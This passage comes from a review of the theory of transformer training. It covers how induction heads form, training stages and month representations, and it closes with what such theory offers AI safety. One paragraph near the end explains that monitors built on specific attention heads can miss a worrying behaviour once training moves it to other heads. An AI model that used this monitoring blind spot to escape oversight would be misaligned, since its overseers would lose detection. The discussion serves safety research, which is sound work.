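*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives almost the same three numbers from the weights of a transformer. The network has two attention layers and a linear output, and it again has to find the label of a repeated item. It has 28,672 weights when each item is described by 32 numbers.

Muşat and colleagues assume that all weights start at zero, that every training step averages over all possible data, and that rotating all the items, all the labels or all the position markers leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient must then be unchanged by these rotations. A square block of weights that connects items to items, for example, must be a multiple of the identity matrix, because no other matrix stays the same under every rotation. They prove that 19 numbers therefore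 describe the whole network throughout training, whatever its size.

In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and they correspond to $a$, $b$ and $c$. When the researchers trained those three alone, the head formed slightly sooner but otherwise in much the same way. The evidence that the other 16 don't matter comes from these experiments, not from the theorem.

The remaining analysis covers only the three numbers. It assumes gradient flow, input vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and a matching item that is always the last in the list. The loss is then exactly

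$$c^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}-\frac{2cs}{s+2N-1}+1,\qquad s=\exp\!\Big(\frac{b\,e^a}{e^a+2N-2}\Big).$$

The final item gives the correct label a share $s/(s+2N-1)$ of its attention, which is $1/(2N)$ at the start. Muşat and colleagues prove that $c$ reaches ½ first, after a time proportional to $N$, followed by $b$ and then $a$, each after a time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the head take about four times as long to form.

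For long contexts, the equations have an approximate solution. While attention is still spread evenly, $c$ approaches 1 at a rate of $1/N$. After that, $b$ grows at a rate of about $e^a/2N^2$, and $a$ is about $b^2/2$. Growth in $b$ raises $a$, which makes $b$ grow faster, so the change is slow for a long time and then very fast. The values of $c$, $b$ and $a$ reach ½ at about $0.7N$, $N^2$ and $1.7N^2$ respectively, and the loss collapses at about $2.5N^2$. With 16 pairs and a learning rate of 1, these times are about 11, 260, 450 and a little over 600.

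Muşat and colleagues count the head as formed once all three numbers exceed ½. At that point in this example, the correct label receives only 3.3% of the attention, up from 3.1% at the start, and the loss is still about 0.97. By their definition, the head therefore forms well before the loss visibly drops, though both times grow as $N^2$.

Their measurements for different values of $N$ agreed with the predicted order and with the quadratic growth. However, they measured a network restricted to the same three numbers, and used a threshold of 0.1 for $a$ and $b$ to make the separation clearer. The agreement therefore mainly confirms the algebra, and no one has tested whether a full transformer follows the same law.

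### Recovering the structure behind the data

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved more about generalisation in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. In their task, a hidden graph fixes which earlier token each token depends on. The graph is the same for all sequences, but each sequence has its own randomly drawn table of probabilities for a token given the one it depends on. If each token depends on the one before it, the best method is an induction head that averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

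They show that the gradient finds the graph by measuring how much information tokens carry about each other. Suppose the tokens are zeros and ones, and each token repeats the previous one 90% of the time in half of the sequences and differs from it 90% of the time in the other half. The signal that makes a token attend to an earlier one is 0.64 for the token just before it, zero for the token two places back, because the two kinds of sequence cancel, and 0.41 for the token three places back. The token that directly influences the current one always produces the largest signal, because information can only be lost along a chain of steps, so the first attention layer learns to attend to that token.

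Nichani and colleagues prove that the trained network comes close to the lowest possible loss on long sequences. They also prove that it generalises well to probability tables unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare. The theorem covers only sequences with the same hidden graph as those in training.

The proof leaves out much of the learning process. It fixes most of the weights in a pattern that the researchers had observed in trained transformers, including an output layer that already works. It also assumes unlimited data and trains the first attention layer before the second. The second layer starts with a small tendency to look for matches. So two of the three pieces that Muşat and colleagues' network has to learn are at least partly in place at the start, which is why the first layer can be trained first.

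| Study | Main assumptions | Predicted formation time | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | loss formula modelled on trained networks | none, only a slow phase and a sudden drop | full networks show both |
| Muşat and colleagues | three numbers, zero start, unlimited data | proportional to $N^2$ | agrees in the three-number network |
| Nichani and colleagues | most weights fixed, layers trained in turn, unlimited data | none, only that suitable training times exist | full transformers reach the same weight pattern |

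### Induction heads in real language models

No theory has predicted when an induction head will form in a language model trained on ordinary text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found the induction ability at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, two openly available models with around a billion weights each.

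Some observations fit the small-scale theories. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the formation of induction heads and found them spread evenly over the run, not clustered at the moment of change. The head kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the training samples in the critical window. The equations of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues also produce a sudden change without any sudden change in the data. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected activations fixed throughout training on artificial data and identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the change, which is experimental evidence for a sequence of dependent steps.

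The theories also don't cover some other observations. Induction heads in the small models match one token exactly, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that those in real models often match several preceding tokens approximately. The heads also don't last. In OLMoE, another openly available model, the two heads with the strongest induction pattern at formation attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as a baseline. By the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1, and other heads had taken over. An equation in which one head forms and stays can't describe this turnover.

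In-context learning also seems to involve more than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked seven Pythia models during training and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. A second kind, function-vector heads, appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. The paper suggests that function-vector heads implement a more complex mechanism than induction heads do. None of the three theories covers how function-vector heads form.

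### Measuring the stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for a general signal of such changes. They used singular learning theory's learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. To estimate it at a given training step, they sampled weights near the current ones with a noisy form of gradient descent and measured how much the loss rose on average. They placed the boundaries between stages where the estimate levelled off.

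For a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, this produced five stages of training. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, it learned common short phrases. An induction circuit formed in the third and fourth. Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages.

The first-layer heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage, and the induction heads in the fourth. In Muşat and colleagues' equations, the first layer develops last. The order may differ because attending to the previous token also helps a language model with common phrases, so it can develop before it is needed for induction, whereas in the artificial task it is useful only for induction.

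The learning coefficient can show that something is changing inside a network, but not what. To find out what the model was learning, Hoogland and colleagues used separate measurements designed for phrases, attention patterns and in-context learning. The coefficient is also calculated from weights already produced by training, so it can't predict when the next stage will begin. Hoogland and colleagues say that the link between the Bayesian theory behind it and stages in deep learning "remains to be understood". Their evidence is that the coefficient and what the model has learned change at the same time, which doesn't establish the causal link implied by "drives" in the paper's title.

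### Why months form a circle

Researchers had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from word counts, and is the strongest 2026 derivation of a language-model feature from training data.

They start from the solved model of word vectors, in which the vectors come from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table $M$, and assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Every row of $M$ is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves.

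The four seasons are a small enough case to work out by hand. Suppose each season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance, near its neighbours 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season exactly as often as chance. The entries of $M$ are then 1, 0.4 and 0. Apart from a part that all four words share, the strongest two eigenvectors both have eigenvalue 1, and they give these coordinates:

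| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.71 |
| Autumn | −0.71 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.71 |

The four words lie on a circle in the order of the year. The last eigenvector adds a small zigzag, moving the words alternately up and down by 0.22. Modular addition gives no frequency an advantage over the others, but here the data make the lowest frequency the strongest.

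For historical years, which don't form a loop, the same method predicts a curved line with ripples. Both predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a language model. The formulas have one free constant, which sets how quickly co-occurrence falls as the times two words refer to get further apart.

The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. If "snow" occurs mostly near winter months and "harvest" near autumn ones, those counts are enough to put the months in order.

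The derivation applies to word vectors. For language models, the evidence is a comparison of the shapes after training. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models learn simple word correlations before more complex ones, which makes a common origin plausible, but they do not derive how a transformer with attention arrives at the circle. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) partly fills this gap. It reports that attention patterns averaged over a whole body of text predict both how each word's average representation changes from layer to layer and the model's path early in training.

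### Doubts about theory at scale

The theories of the induction head assume random vectors or a simple hidden graph, and the theory of the months assumes a regular ring. Natural data may have no such short description. Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because functions such as telling dogs from cats are so hard to write down. But they say a theory may need only a few statistics of the data, because models often seem to learn from a small set of them. For the months, counts of word pairs were enough. It is much less clear which statistics would explain how a model learns to write computer programs, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the open problems.

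Some AI safety researchers who discussed the paper online went further. They argued that the theory of training is already sophisticated, so its weak connection to large models suggests that the missing structure is in the data. Others replied that different learners generalise differently from the same data, so a theory of data alone can't be enough. The gap in test accuracy between the Inception network and the fully connected one, which trained on the same photographs, supports their reply.

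A second doubt is that the only way to find out what a network will learn may be to train it. Simon and colleagues aim to predict coarse statistics, which they compare to predicting the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The billion-weight models give this approach some support. The induction ability appeared early in all of them, although the heads responsible kept changing, so a theory might predict the ability without predicting the heads. But nobody knows yet whether the properties of large models that people care about most can be predicted this way.

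The third doubt is practical, because engineers still choose most training settings by trial and error. Simon and colleagues answer with several examples of useful theory:

- scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data and computing power;
- rules for transferring settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones;
- new optimisers;
- methods based on the tangent kernel for tracing a model's behaviour back to training examples.

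The scaling laws are weak evidence of what derivation can achieve, since researchers found them by measurement. One critical reviewer of the paper accepts the rules for transferring settings as the main success, but argues that experiments or a simple linear model would have led to the same rules. The reviewer adds that most of the theory explains already known effects, and that engineers working on large models report little use for it. Simon and colleagues also point out that deep learning's success is recent and that major sciences took decades to develop. This is a good reason to keep working on a theory, but it isn't evidence that one will arrive.

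### What a coarse theory would offer AI safety

Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI systems, and that this is difficult when nobody can describe the technology clearly. A theory of training could identify the quantities worth measuring. It could also test assumptions behind interpretability research, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that a circuit sits in a particular set of components.

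The changing induction heads show why the second point matters. Suppose a safety team finds the heads that carry out some worrying behaviour and monitors them. If training continues, other heads may take over the behaviour, and the monitor will no longer detect it. With a theory that predicted when this happens, the team would know when to repeat its analysis, even if the theory couldn't predict which heads would be involved.

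Such a theory would be much less help in predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem of Nichani and colleagues is one of the few that cover them, but its guarantee is narrow. A network trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous one will handle new probability tables. If each token depends on the one two places back, the first attention layer still attends one place back, and the guarantee no longer applies. To use a result like this for a language model, a safety team would have to know which features of the training data will stay the same after release.

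A theory of average behaviour also explains little about rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, those answers barely affect its average loss. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would still produce a thousand such answers daily.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of training is too low-level to settle questions about meaning on its own. They leave mechanisms to interpretability, and a model's capabilities, personality and goals to a kind of psychology of models. Critics from AI safety see this as a serious limitation, because auditing a particular network would require explaining the algorithm inside it, which the theory isn't meant to do.
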